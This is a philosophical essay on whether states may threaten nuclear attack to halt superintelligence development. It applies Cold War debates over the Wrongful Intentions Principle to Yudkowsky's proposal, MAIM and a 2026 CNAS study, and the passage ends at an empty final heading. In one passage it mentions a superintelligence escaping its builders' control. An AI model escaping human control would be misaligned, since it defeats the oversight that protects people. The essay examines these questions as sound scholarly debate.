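# The Ethics of Threatening Nuclear Retaliation to Stop AI Development

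## What a nuclear threat against AI development would involve

Some researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. A government that agreed, and that learned that a rival was trying to build such a system, would have reason to look for any threat that might make the rival stop. The most frightening threat would be a nuclear attack. But a nuclear attack on the rival's cities would kill enormous numbers of people who had nothing to do with its AI projects, and on most moral views that would be wrong even if the projects were dangerous. This raises the question of whether a state may threaten a nuclear attack that it would be wrong to carry out, if the threat might prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss caused by advanced AI.

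During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each stood ready to destroy the other's cities in response to a nuclear attack, and philosophers and theologians argued about whether such threats were ethical. Little published philosophy applies their arguments directly to AI. Applying them takes some care, because a strike threatened against an AI project would be a response to AI development rather than to a nuclear attack, and whoever carried it out would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

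### Deterrence, compellence and first use

Deterrence means giving people reason to expect that an act will fail or bring them too much harm. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when the threat makes the act look futile, and deterrence by punishment when the threat promises harm in return, whether or not that harm would undo the act. A threat to destroy a data centre before it finishes training a model is mostly denial, since the rival would lose what it was trying to build. A threat to destroy the rival's capital is punishment, since it might leave the data centre undamaged.

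Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of a threat to make someone stop what they have begun. Strategists usually regard it as harder than deterrence, because a compellent threat needs a deadline and the rival has to give in publicly. A deterrent threat can stand for decades without anyone losing face, since the rival only has to keep refraining from something. Much of the work that worries AI researchers is already under way, so demanding that a country halt it would be compellence. If nobody had yet exceeded an agreed limit on computing power, a threat to enforce that limit would be deterrence. In practice, deterrence could turn into compellence while a large data centre was being built.

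Either sort of threat needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Nobody is likely to overlook a nuclear explosion over a city, but the approach of very powerful AI may be much less obvious. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be "neither discrete nor observable". It defines AGI as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A government making a threat would therefore have to tie it to a stand-in, such as the number of chips in one place or a model's scores on certain tests. The penalty would then fall on anyone who crossed that line, even if their project was never going to be dangerous.

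In nuclear strategy, "retaliation" ordinarily means answering a nuclear attack. Nuclear "retaliation" against AI development would instead be first use, which means using nuclear weapons in a conflict where nobody else has yet done so, because the rival would have been building AI without attacking anyone. Defenders of Cold War deterrence could say that their side would never use nuclear weapons first and that, if the threat worked, none would be used at all. Someone who proposed threatening cities over AI could make only the latter claim. The threat would also bring the possibility of nuclear attack into a dispute that had so far been about computers. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the threatening government would be putting its own population in danger too.

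### Three acts that the debate runs together

A *threat against cities* is a threat to answer AI development with nuclear attack on population centres. Any deterrent effect comes from fear of mass death, so civilian deaths are the means of the threat and not a side effect. Nobody dies if the threat succeeds, but if it fails, the government that made it must either kill a great many people after the project has gone ahead anyway or reveal that it was bluffing.

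A *nuclear strike on the facility* is the use of a nuclear weapon against the data centre or power supply of an AI project, to stop it. The destruction itself stops the project, and the deaths of people who live nearby are a side effect. The number of deaths would depend on whether the site was, for example, in a desert or on the edge of a large city. It is not obvious why a government would choose a nuclear weapon, since ordinary bombs are enough to attack a data centre, as Stokes observes in the CNAS study (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The nuclear option would start to matter if a state had put its computers deep underground, or somewhere that conventional weapons could not reach in time.

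A *conventional strike that risks nuclear war* is a non-nuclear attack on an AI project by an attacker who accepts that nuclear war might follow but hopes it won't. If millions die, it is because another government chose to respond with nuclear weapons, though the attacker knew this could happen.

A government could threaten either kind of strike as well as carry it out, but the moral puzzle then looks different. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons and the rival keeps building. The government still has its original reason to bomb, because doing so would still stop the project. If the strike would be permissible, threatening it is not especially paradoxical. The threat against cities is peculiar because the reason for making it (the rival might stop) has gone by the time the government would have to act on it. A state could also combine the acts in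 a single policy, bombing a data centre with conventional weapons and threatening the other side's cities to discourage a reply. Anyone judging that policy would need to judge both parts.

### Yudkowsky's proposal and the dispute over its meaning

Most of the public argument goes back to a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long argued that superintelligence built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too short. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for any training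 run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was assembling a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. In the passage that drew the most attention, he asked governments to state openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be ready to "run some risk" of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

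Some readers took this as a call for nuclear threats. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". His article contains no such sentence. He described an airstrike on a data centre and wrote that states should tolerate a risk of nuclear war. Tolerating that risk is different from threatening a nuclear attack, though it can also be bad.

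The headline is more accurate than the sentence about nuking countries. Yudkowsky did rank extinction as worse than nuclear war, and since he expects superintelligence to cause extinction, he would presumably prefer even a terrible war to building it. VICE also objected, more substantially, that an American airstrike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one on a data centre in Texas, would start a war, "full stop". If that is correct, "some risk" understates what Yudkowsky was asking governments to accept. The nuclear risk would then depend largely on how likely such a war was to become nuclear, and the article gives no estimate.

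Yudkowsky later said that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He had meant that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, "even if the non-signatory country is a nuclear power" and even if it threatened nuclear retaliation for the strike. In this version, the country building the data centre makes the nuclear threat, and the states enforcing the ban refuse to be deterred by it.

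Critics replied that he was still proposing to threaten nuclear-armed countries with bombing. That seems right, and he did not deny it in his clarification. He wanted the policy made "explicit in international diplomacy", and announcing in advance that one will bomb a certain kind of building is a threat. He has argued that announcing it is safer because a government willing to bomb a data centre in dire enough circumstances is less likely to stumble into war if everyone knows what those circumstances are. The threat in the article is therefore of a conventional strike that risks nuclear war, not of an attack on cities.

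Yudkowsky's more recent writing emphasises law. His 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. On the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that some governments might not believe the danger and might go ahead regardless. They propose a treaty with monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking that states comply. In a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes an arrangement in which states would gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He says he would be ashamed to pretend that this involves no force, but the force is "meant to be predictable,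 predicted, avoidable, and avoided", much as people can stay out of prison when the law and its penalties are known.

The comparison with law fits some states better than others. A state that signs a treaty and then breaks it has at least agreed to the rule. Critics of the 2023 article raised the case of a small country that never signed and wants to train a model to find a cure for a disease its people suffer from. Other states would order it to stop, and threaten to bomb it if it refused, under a rule it had no part in making. Yudkowsky would have to reply that a data centre capable of killing everyone endangers people outside the country, whatever its owners intend, so outsiders do not need the country's consent. The strength of that reply depends largely on how sure anyone can be that a given data centre is that dangerous.

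### Sabotage, strikes and the Chinese reply

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also arrived at the idea of attacking AI projects, but they started from the balance of power between states. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such sabotage is relatively easy, and that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation, whether or not anyone has announced it.

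The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) makes it sound more like nuclear deterrence than it is. Mutual assured destruction was deterrence by punishment, because it threatened whole populations. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because it threatens the AI project itself, and a state that carried out the threat would gain by stopping its rival's project. A physical strike on a leading AI power would be conventional, but it would risk nuclear war because these powers have nuclear weapons.

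MAIM also depends on timing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think tank IAPS breaks the argument into separate claims and lists reasons for and against each ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One claim is that China would see an American lead coming early enough to act. If AI went from roughly its present level to superintelligence over months or years, China would probably have time. A much faster rise could catch China off guard, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. IAPS grants that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could leave China too little time, but thinks one would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

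Another consideration on the IAPS list is that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival noticed and acted. If so, a state with a secure arsenal has less reason to fear domination by whoever builds superintelligence first, and less reason to start a war to prevent it. That should somewhat reassure a government worried about China or the United States, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry that the AI would escape the control of the government that built it. Nuclear arsenals deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and it is far from clear that a superintelligence acting on its own would have anything comparable to lose.

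Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, brought the subject closer to policy with the CNAS study of August 2026. Stokes assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what the United States and China would do. One of the study's nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold an exercise to explore the circumstances in which Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and the methods it might use. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with both China and allies, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

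As with Yudkowsky, some of the coverage was blunter than the text. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, summed up the idea as bombing China's data centres "to smithereens". An exercise to find out whether and when to intervene falls well short of a recommendation to bomb, but strikes are plainly among the options Stokes has in mind. In the passages that Wilkins quotes, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and says that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which suggests that other methods might. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for.

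The most direct talk of nuclear weapons in this exchange came from the Chinese side. A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), describes the response of Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Hu wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and extend its retaliation to the American mainland. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called the final card in any military confrontation between the two countries. According to 蕃新聞, he added that he did not want a war, and that only the certainty of severe consequences would prevent one.

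Hu is a commentator and no longer edits the paper, so his article is not a threat by the Chinese government. The other proposals are not government threats either, since they come from private researchers, a former technology executive, the head of a company and a think-tank analyst. Hu's argument and the nuclear threat that Yudkowsky imagined in his clarification are still ordinary deterrence by punishment, meant to protect an AI project. In both cases, the party that might use nuclear weapons is the one whose data centre is under attack.

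Threatening cities to stop AI development therefore goes further than either Yudkowsky's article or the central mechanism of MAIM requires. It still deserves examination because the ranking in the *TIME* article seems to point towards it, although it does not follow from the ranking alone and Yudkowsky does not draw that conclusion. If preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing nuclear war, one could ask why a government should threaten only a building when threatening a city might work better. But someone can believe that one outcome is worse than another and still hold that certain ways of preventing it are wrong.

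### The ethical background

The just-war tradition, which is partly religious and partly legal, concerns when and how states may fight. Four of its tests matter most here. Just cause requires a sufficient wrong to resist, normally an armed attack, and training a model does not obviously qualify. Last resort requires that peaceful means have no reasonable prospect of success, which is hard to argue while diplomacy is still moving. In early September 2026, American and Chinese officials were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, as 蕃新聞 noted. Proportionality requires that the expected harm not be excessive for the good in view. Discrimination requires fighters to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it includes non-combatant immunity, which forbids deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. A government that carried out a threat against cities would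 deliberately break that rule. For the two kinds of strike on a data centre, more of the argument would be about proportionality and whether the people and machines inside are legitimate targets.

These tests apply most readily to the use of force, and a threat that works involves no use of force, so the argument also needs more general moral theory. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its results. They would weigh the chance that the threat averts a catastrophe, on which estimates differ enormously, against the chance that it fails and brings on a war. On this view the threat could be right because it might save everyone, even if the attack would be wrong because bombing the cities of a rival who has already ignored the threat might save nobody. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are wrong even when they would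 produce the best results, so they can easily condemn the attack. The threat is harder for them to judge, because a government that makes it sincerely has formed a conditional intention, which is an intention to attack if a stated condition is met, and the condition may never be met. Those who think the government has already done wrong by forming this intention usually appeal to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what one knows would be wrong.

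## Whether it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do

Suppose a government sincerely announces that it will destroy a rival's largest cities if the rival trains a superintelligence. The rival stops, and nobody dies. Many of the philosophers who wrote about Cold War deterrence would say that the government had still done something seriously wrong. Applied to AI, their argument has three premises:

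1. It would be wrong to kill the people of the rival's cities because their government had trained a superintelligence.
2. A government that sincerely threatens to kill them intends to kill them if the training goes ahead.
3. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what one knows would be wrong.

If all three premises are true, the threat is wrong even if it works, so anyone defending the threat has to reject at least one. It is hard to deny that the killing would be wrong, since most of the victims would have had no part in the project and their deaths would not undo it. It is also hard to deny that a sincere threat includes an intention to attack, so most of the dispute has been about the last premise, the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

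A condition can make an intention acceptable if meeting it would make the act itself acceptable. The English philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), gives the example of intending to imprison someone if a court convicts him. It would be unjust to intend to imprison him regardless of the verdict, but the conditional intention is acceptable because a conviction would make the imprisonment just. A government's decision to train a model provides no comparable justification for killing the people who live in its capital. If it would be wrong to kill them in those circumstances, then on Kenny's view it is also wrong to form the conditional intention to kill them.

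### Why the principle seems obvious

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka made the best-known challenge to the principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He thought almost everyone accepted it because it seemed so obvious that philosophers rarely argued for it, although he found it at least implicit in writers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham.

Kavka gave three reasons for thinking it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. If someone plans a murder and fails only because the intended victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is just as bad as a murderer. If he changes his mind instead, we think he has corrected a moral failing, which suggests that his intention was already wrong. And we often treat an intention as the beginning of the act, so it is natural to judge the two alike.

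All of this seems to apply to conditional intentions too. Kavka imagined resolving to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insulted him again. The neighbour never does. Kavka thought he would be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if the neighbour had insulted him and he had carried out the killing.

These are good reasons for thinking badly of a person who intends to do wrong, but weaker reasons for thinking it is always wrong to form such an intention, because a bad person can sometimes do the right thing. In the neighbour example, the man's intention to kill also does no good, and he isn't trying to save anyone by forming it. The principle seems less obvious when someone forms such an intention to save others.

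### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka imagined a nuclear-armed nation, N, facing a superpower rival. N thinks that threatening retaliation is its only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack, or nuclear blackmail that would end in the rival dominating the world. N is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also recognises that if the rival did attack, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

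Kavka called this kind of case a special deterrent situation. The person or government making the threat, whom he called the defender, must reasonably and correctly believe that four conditions hold:

- The defender probably cannot prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence without intending, conditionally, to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people.
- This intention would very likely deter the offence.
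- The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the harm from the sanction would be roughly similar to the harm from the offence, or smaller.
- The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the sanction if the offence took place.

Because the beliefs must be correct, a government that sincerely but wrongly thinks its threat is necessary is not in a special deterrent situation, however good its evidence.

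When Kavka reprinted the argument in his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he changed the condition about the size of the harms. He now required that, given the harms and their probabilities, a rational utilitarian evaluation would substantially favour having the intention. Suppose, for illustration, that the offence would kill 100 million people and that the defender would certainly retaliate, killing another 100 million. With the threat in place there is a 5% chance of the offence, so the expected number of deaths is 5% of 200 million, or 10 million. If the offence would have been 80% likely without the threat, the expected number without it is 80 million, so the threat prevents 70 million deaths on average. If the offence would have been only 8% likely, the expected number without the threat is 8 million, so the threat adds 2 million deaths on average. The harms are the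 same size in both cases, but the revised condition directly excludes the second because it takes account of how likely the offence was without the threat.

Kavka also needed a moral assumption. Utilitarians believe that the right act is always the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Kavka assumed only that this is true when a very great deal of utility is at stake, enough to override other moral considerations, and he restricted even this in three ways.

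One restriction is that the stakes must be negative, so the assumption covers preventing disasters but not producing large benefits. Another is that people would probably suffer serious injustices if the agent did not perform the most useful act. Kavka doubted that one may do someone a serious injustice merely to benefit others, but found it much more plausible that one may do so to prevent a disaster that itself involves grave injustice. The last restriction is that the most useful act must carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. He added this for absolutists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever happens. An absolutist about killing can accept the assumption, because forming an intention to kill is not killing and, in a special deterrent situation, will probably not lead to it.

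In a special deterrent situation, retaliating would be wrong by definition. But forming the intention to retaliate is very likely to prevent a disaster and carries only a small risk of killing anyone, so by the assumption about utility it is right. This gives the first paradox, that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. If that is true, the Wrongful Intentions Principle is false as it stands.

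Kavka's explanation was that the principle makes the morality of an intention depend entirely on the act intended. This usually works, because the main effect of most intentions is that the person acts on them. But a deterrent intention also changes what somebody else does, whether or not the defender ever acts on it. Kavka called these "autonomous effects". If the deterrent works, the defender never has occasion to carry out the intention.

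The defender's motives are also unusual. People who intend to do something generally want to do it, or want something it would bring about. The defender wants to *have* the intention because having it deters, and may have no desire to retaliate. The man who resolves to kill his neighbour has the usual kind of motive. His case would be closer to the defender's if his resolution were the only thing keeping the neighbour from murdering a family, but it would then matter whom he was threatening to kill.

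Kavka spent the rest of the paper describing the difficulties his solution raises. He argued that a rational and morally good agent would be unable to form the intention to retaliate, and that it might even be right for such an agent to try to become worse in order to form it. In 1978 he said he could not see a fully satisfactory solution. By 1987 he had decided that the best response to the first paradox was to restrict the principle so that it did not apply to deterrent intentions of this kind.

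### A will already set on murder

Kenny rejects Kavka's conclusion. He thinks that forbidding an act already limits what anyone may plan to do, and he quotes the philosopher Barrie Paskins, who thought a separate ban on the intention would be unnecessary. On this view, a leader who accepts that bombing cities is ruled out cannot then ask whether planning to bomb them might be useful.

Kenny also discusses an argument very like Kavka's, which the journalist Clifford Longley had attributed to the theologian Gerard Hughes. If I have a duty to prevent certain circumstances, and can be sure of preventing them only by intending to do something immoral if they arise, then the intention may not be immoral. Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never happen. A leader who was certain of success would have no real intention to retaliate, and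 in practice nobody is certain. Kenny calls this reply decisive, but it isn't, because, as Kavka pointed out, the defence of deterrence needs only a high enough chance of success. Butler's reply establishes that a sincere threat involves some risk of killing innocent people, which Kavka had always accepted.

Kenny is more persuasive about the people who would do the killing. He concedes that a president or prime minister might not have a settled intention to use nuclear weapons, and that a mere willingness to use them, kept as a real option, may be enough to deter. But he thinks it is equally wrong to be willing to do what is absolutely wrong. Whatever the leader privately thinks, everyone in the chain of command must be ready to give or carry out an order to massacre millions. Kenny regards the military profession as honourable, even noble, and is horrified by a policy that makes such readiness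 the mark of a good serviceman. He suggests asking defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed. He calls anyone who sincerely answers that he would use the weapons "a man with murder in his heart".

Kenny argues that states of mind matter even before anyone has been attacked, because they would have enormous practical importance in a nuclear war. An American president might have to decide within the 30-minute flight time of a missile, so what people had planned and intended in peacetime would largely determine what they did. This is a good point about the Cold War, but it applies less well to AI. A government that had threatened cities over a training run would not usually have missiles heading towards it and might have days or months to reconsider, so its intention would be less likely to lead to an attack. The rival would know this too, and so would have less reason to believe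 the threat.

The most thorough defence of the principle is *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by the constitutional lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez, all Catholics. Grisez (1982) had already argued that the American deterrent was wrong because the threat contained "the precise intent to kill", not because the weapons were nuclear or were there to deter.

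According to James Hanink's review, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez hold that an act has an external side, which changes the world, and an internal side, which changes the person who acts. They think someone who intends to kill innocent people if certain things happen has already taken on the character of a murderer. Their example is a bank robber who takes a hostage and intends to kill him if the guards attack. The robber doesn't want to kill the hostage, doesn't expect the guards to attack, and makes the threat only to stop them. His intention, like a government's, is conditional, reluctant and meant to deter, but nobody thinks this excuses him.

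Kavka answered a similar example from the philosopher James Sterba, in which a gunman threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing a serious injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child's life, Kavka thought it would no longer be clear that he does wrong by forming the intention to shoot. The same reply works against the bank robber example, since guards who try to stop a robbery do nothing unjust.

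But the person facing the gun in Kavka's revised example is the thief, whereas the people facing the sanction in a special deterrent situation are innocent. For the example to match, the gunman would have to threaten to shoot the thief's small daughter. I suspect many readers who would excuse the first threat would not excuse this one. The people of a city threatened over their government's AI project are in the daughter's position. This does not prove the principle, but it does mean that Kavka's example supports his exception less than it first seems to.

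Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), tried to identify what is wrong with putting innocent people in that position. As Kavka reports the argument, Dworkin imagined two devices that could each deflect half of an enemy's incoming missiles. The first can only send them back to where they came from, and the second can send them to cities chosen in advance. If the enemy's bases are near its cities, the two devices might kill equally many people. Dworkin would allow the first device but not the second, because only the second endangers civilians as a means of deterring the attack. If the enemy moved its bases to a desert, the owner of the first device would be content to see the danger to civilians disappear.

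Kavka agreed that this might show who has better values, but did not agree that the second device was impermissible. He argued that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it might injure a passerby. This comparison does not answer Dworkin's point, because throwing out the dynamite would save you even if the street were empty, while a threat against cities works only if there are people in them.

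Dworkin also thought that someone making a deterrent threat should be able to show the people it puts at risk that they benefit from it overall. Kavka considered this too strict, since a quarantine may be justified without benefiting the people confined. A threat to stop AI development might conceivably meet the requirement, because if a superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone, the people in the threatened cities would be among those saved. They could still object that nobody had asked them, and that they were being used to pressure a government they might not support.

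Those who hold to the principle have to accept the consequences of not making the threat. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez did so openly. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they expected that a West without nuclear weapons would at best have to defer to the Soviet Union as Finland did, and at worst share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They believed that defending democratic societies was a serious duty, but that a duty does not justify every means of fulfilling it. Hanink compares this with the duty to care for the sick, which does not allow doctors to take a healthy person's kidneys for patients who will otherwise die.

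Giving up the threat would have much worse consequences if it really is the only way to prevent human extinction. Poland and Czechoslovakia survived Soviet domination, and their people could hope for something better later. Anyone who applies the principle without exceptions must say that a government should let everyone die, including the people it would have threatened, when it could probably have saved them by forming an intention it would probably never carry out. Some people will accept that, and others will decide that one of the premises is wrong. James Turner Johnson, for example, reviewing *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism* for a general readership, found the book's argument compelling within its own framework but mistaken. He objected that it confused a historical and contingent principle, partly a matter of prudence, with the absolute command not to kill the innocent.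 This objection challenges how absolute the ban on killing is, and anyone who makes it has to say when the ban can be overridden.

### McMahan's objections to arguing from intention

Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the Wrongful Intentions Principle as a basis for condemning deterrence, though he thinks there are other, strong moral arguments against deterrence.

McMahan considers three reasons why it might be wrong to intend a wrong. The first is that intending something makes one more likely to do it. But a deterrent intention might make nuclear war less likely overall, so this explanation still depends on weighing probabilities and outcomes. The second is that the intention corrupts the person who has it. McMahan finds it bizarre to object to nuclear deterrence because it is bad for Ronald Reagan or Margaret Thatcher, when the people with most to fear are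 those the weapons might kill. The third is that the intention is wrong in itself, which he thinks is what defenders of the argument usually mean.

McMahan then asks whether the ban on such intentions is absolute. If it isn't, sufficiently good consequences could outweigh it, and a supporter of deterrence can say that the intention is an evil worth accepting for the sake of peace. If it is absolute, he thinks the result is absurd. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute prohibition, so in his view it is equally wrong to break any of them. A government that deters an attack without hurting anyone would then act as wrongly as one that used its nuclear weapons. McMahan allows that using the weapons would have worse consequences and show a worse character, but he still finds it incredible that the two acts could be equally wrong in themselves.

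An absolutist might reply that some acts are never permissible and yet differ in how wrong they are. Perjury and murder could both be forbidden without exception, and murder could still be worse. McMahan's argument depends on a strict link between how wrong an act is and what would excuse it, and an absolutist need not accept that link.

McMahan also doubted that the principle's supporters really believed it. The US Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill innocent people but did not call for unilateral disarmament. Paskins also condemned the intention but wanted only deep cuts in the arsenal. He compared the situation to an affair that a man should not end abruptly because his mistress is suicidally dependent on him. Nobody would recommend that a country bombing cities stop gradually. This is a fair criticism of the bishops and Paskins, but it does not apply to Finnis, Boyle and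 Grisez, who two years later called for the West to renounce its deterrent immediately.

McMahan's most effective objection is an example involving two undemocratic countries, Sinceria and Incertia, both facing a hostile nuclear power. Each needs only a small number of nuclear weapons, and only a few people control them. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the argument from intention and have deliberately not decided whether they would retaliate, though they know they might do so under pressure. Their enemy senses the hesitation and is therefore more likely to attack.

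For illustration, suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance of being attacked and, if attacked, a 50% chance of retaliating. Sinceria then has a 1% chance of killing the enemy's civilians, and Incertia has a 5% chance. The argument from intention implies that Sinceria is in the wrong, but not that Incertia is, even though Incertia is five times as likely to commit the massacre.

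Kenny could reply that Incertia's leaders are also at fault, because they have kept the massacre open as an option. That would remove the odd result that Incertia escapes criticism, but it would not explain why what the leaders have in mind should matter so much more than how likely each group is to kill people.

In McMahan's other example, a head of state has sole control of the country's nuclear weapons and would never use them. An enemy will probably launch a nuclear attack if the leader gives up the deterrent, but the chance of attack is negligible if the leader keeps it. Nobody else knows that the threat is a bluff, so the officers who would launch the missiles sincerely intend to do so if ordered. Keeping the deterrent carries no risk that the leader will use it, and it probably saves millions of lives. The argument implies that this policy is wrong because it cannot work without the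 officers' wrongful intentions, but McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to pursue it.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would presumably disagree, since they too point out that the crews cannot be bluffing and count this against the whole policy. I find McMahan's judgement more plausible. The officers may be badly at fault, but it is hard to believe that millions of people should die so that the officers can avoid having an intention they will never act on.

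McMahan would replace the principle about intention with one about risk. Other things being equal, he says, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that carries such a risk in one's name. This accounts for Sinceria, Incertia and the bluffing leader much better. But it does not show that nuclear threats are wrong whatever the consequences, because McMahan accepts that a large enough difference in expected outcomes could outweigh the wrong of taking the risk. An opponent of threatening cities over AI who adopts his principle can no longer say that the threat is wrong however likely extinction is, and has to argue about how likely the threat is to work, how likely the government would be to carry it out and how dangerous the AI project is.

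### Whether intentions bear on permissibility at all

Some later philosophers have doubted whether a person's intentions affect what they may do, even outside deterrence. In her 1991 paper *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs, when what he needs to know about is the factory, the hospital and the war. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions generally matter to how we should judge a person and what we can expect them to do next, and much less often to whether the act is permissible.

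If that is right, the Wrongful Intentions Principle mistakes a fact about the defender's character for a reason why the defender may not make the threat. But Thomson's example does not fully apply to threats. The pilot's bombs will do the same damage whatever he intends, whereas a government that sincerely intends to attack if its threat fails may actually do so. Even if intentions do not matter in themselves, we would still need to know whether the government was sincere to judge how dangerous its policy was. This is close to McMahan's view that the intention matters mainly because of the risk.

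Many people explain the moral difference between bombing a city and bombing a data centre near a city by saying that the attacker intends the civilian deaths in the first case and only foresees them in the second. Anyone who denies that intentions affect permissibility needs another explanation, or has to treat the two attacks as equally permissible when they would kill the same number of people for the same benefit.

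Kavka later took a less sweeping position. In 1978 he had stated the principle as a ban on *intending* what one knows to be wrong. In his 1987 book he stated it as a ban on *forming the intention*, which makes it easier to separate forming an intention from having one. He conceded to his critics that there is something morally wrong with a deterrent intention, and with the character of whoever has it. He denied only that forming one must be wrong. His later position keeps most of what makes the principle seem obvious, since the cases of the interrupted murderer and the angry neighbour are mainly about how bad those people are.

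*Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a University of Wisconsin doctoral dissertation, rejects this compromise. It argues that any moral theory capable of guiding action must include the Wrongful Intentions Principle, because an agent cannot separate the question of what to intend from that of what to do. On Kavka's view, a leader who asks for advice about the rival's AI project should be told to intend to bomb the cities if the project goes ahead, and also told not to bomb them if it does. It is hard to see how anyone who understood the reasons for both pieces of advice could follow them. According to the dissertation, this makes rejecting the principle incoherent. Kavka would say that it shows how strange the situation is, and that we may need someone less than perfectly good to handle it.

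David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. A moral version of his argument would resolve the conflict by keeping the Wrongful Intentions Principle and giving up the premise that retaliation is wrong. A government that was right to threaten the cities would then be right to destroy them, even after the superintelligence existed and the attack could achieve nothing. Accepting this seems much worse than admitting an exception to the principle.

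David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka against both Gauthier and Kenny. He thought one could consistently approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. He found it harder to judge the people who form the intention and stand ready to carry it out. If American deterrence were a case of this kind, Lewis wrote, the missile crews would be patriots who had protected their country in the best way possible, but they would also be prepared to massacre people who were mostly victims of the Soviet government. Lewis accepted both descriptions and thought that only God at a last judgement would need a single verdict.

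Lewis called the paradox "good fun for philosophers" but complained that it did only harm in public debate, because it had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

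## Whether AI development fits the conditions of the paradox

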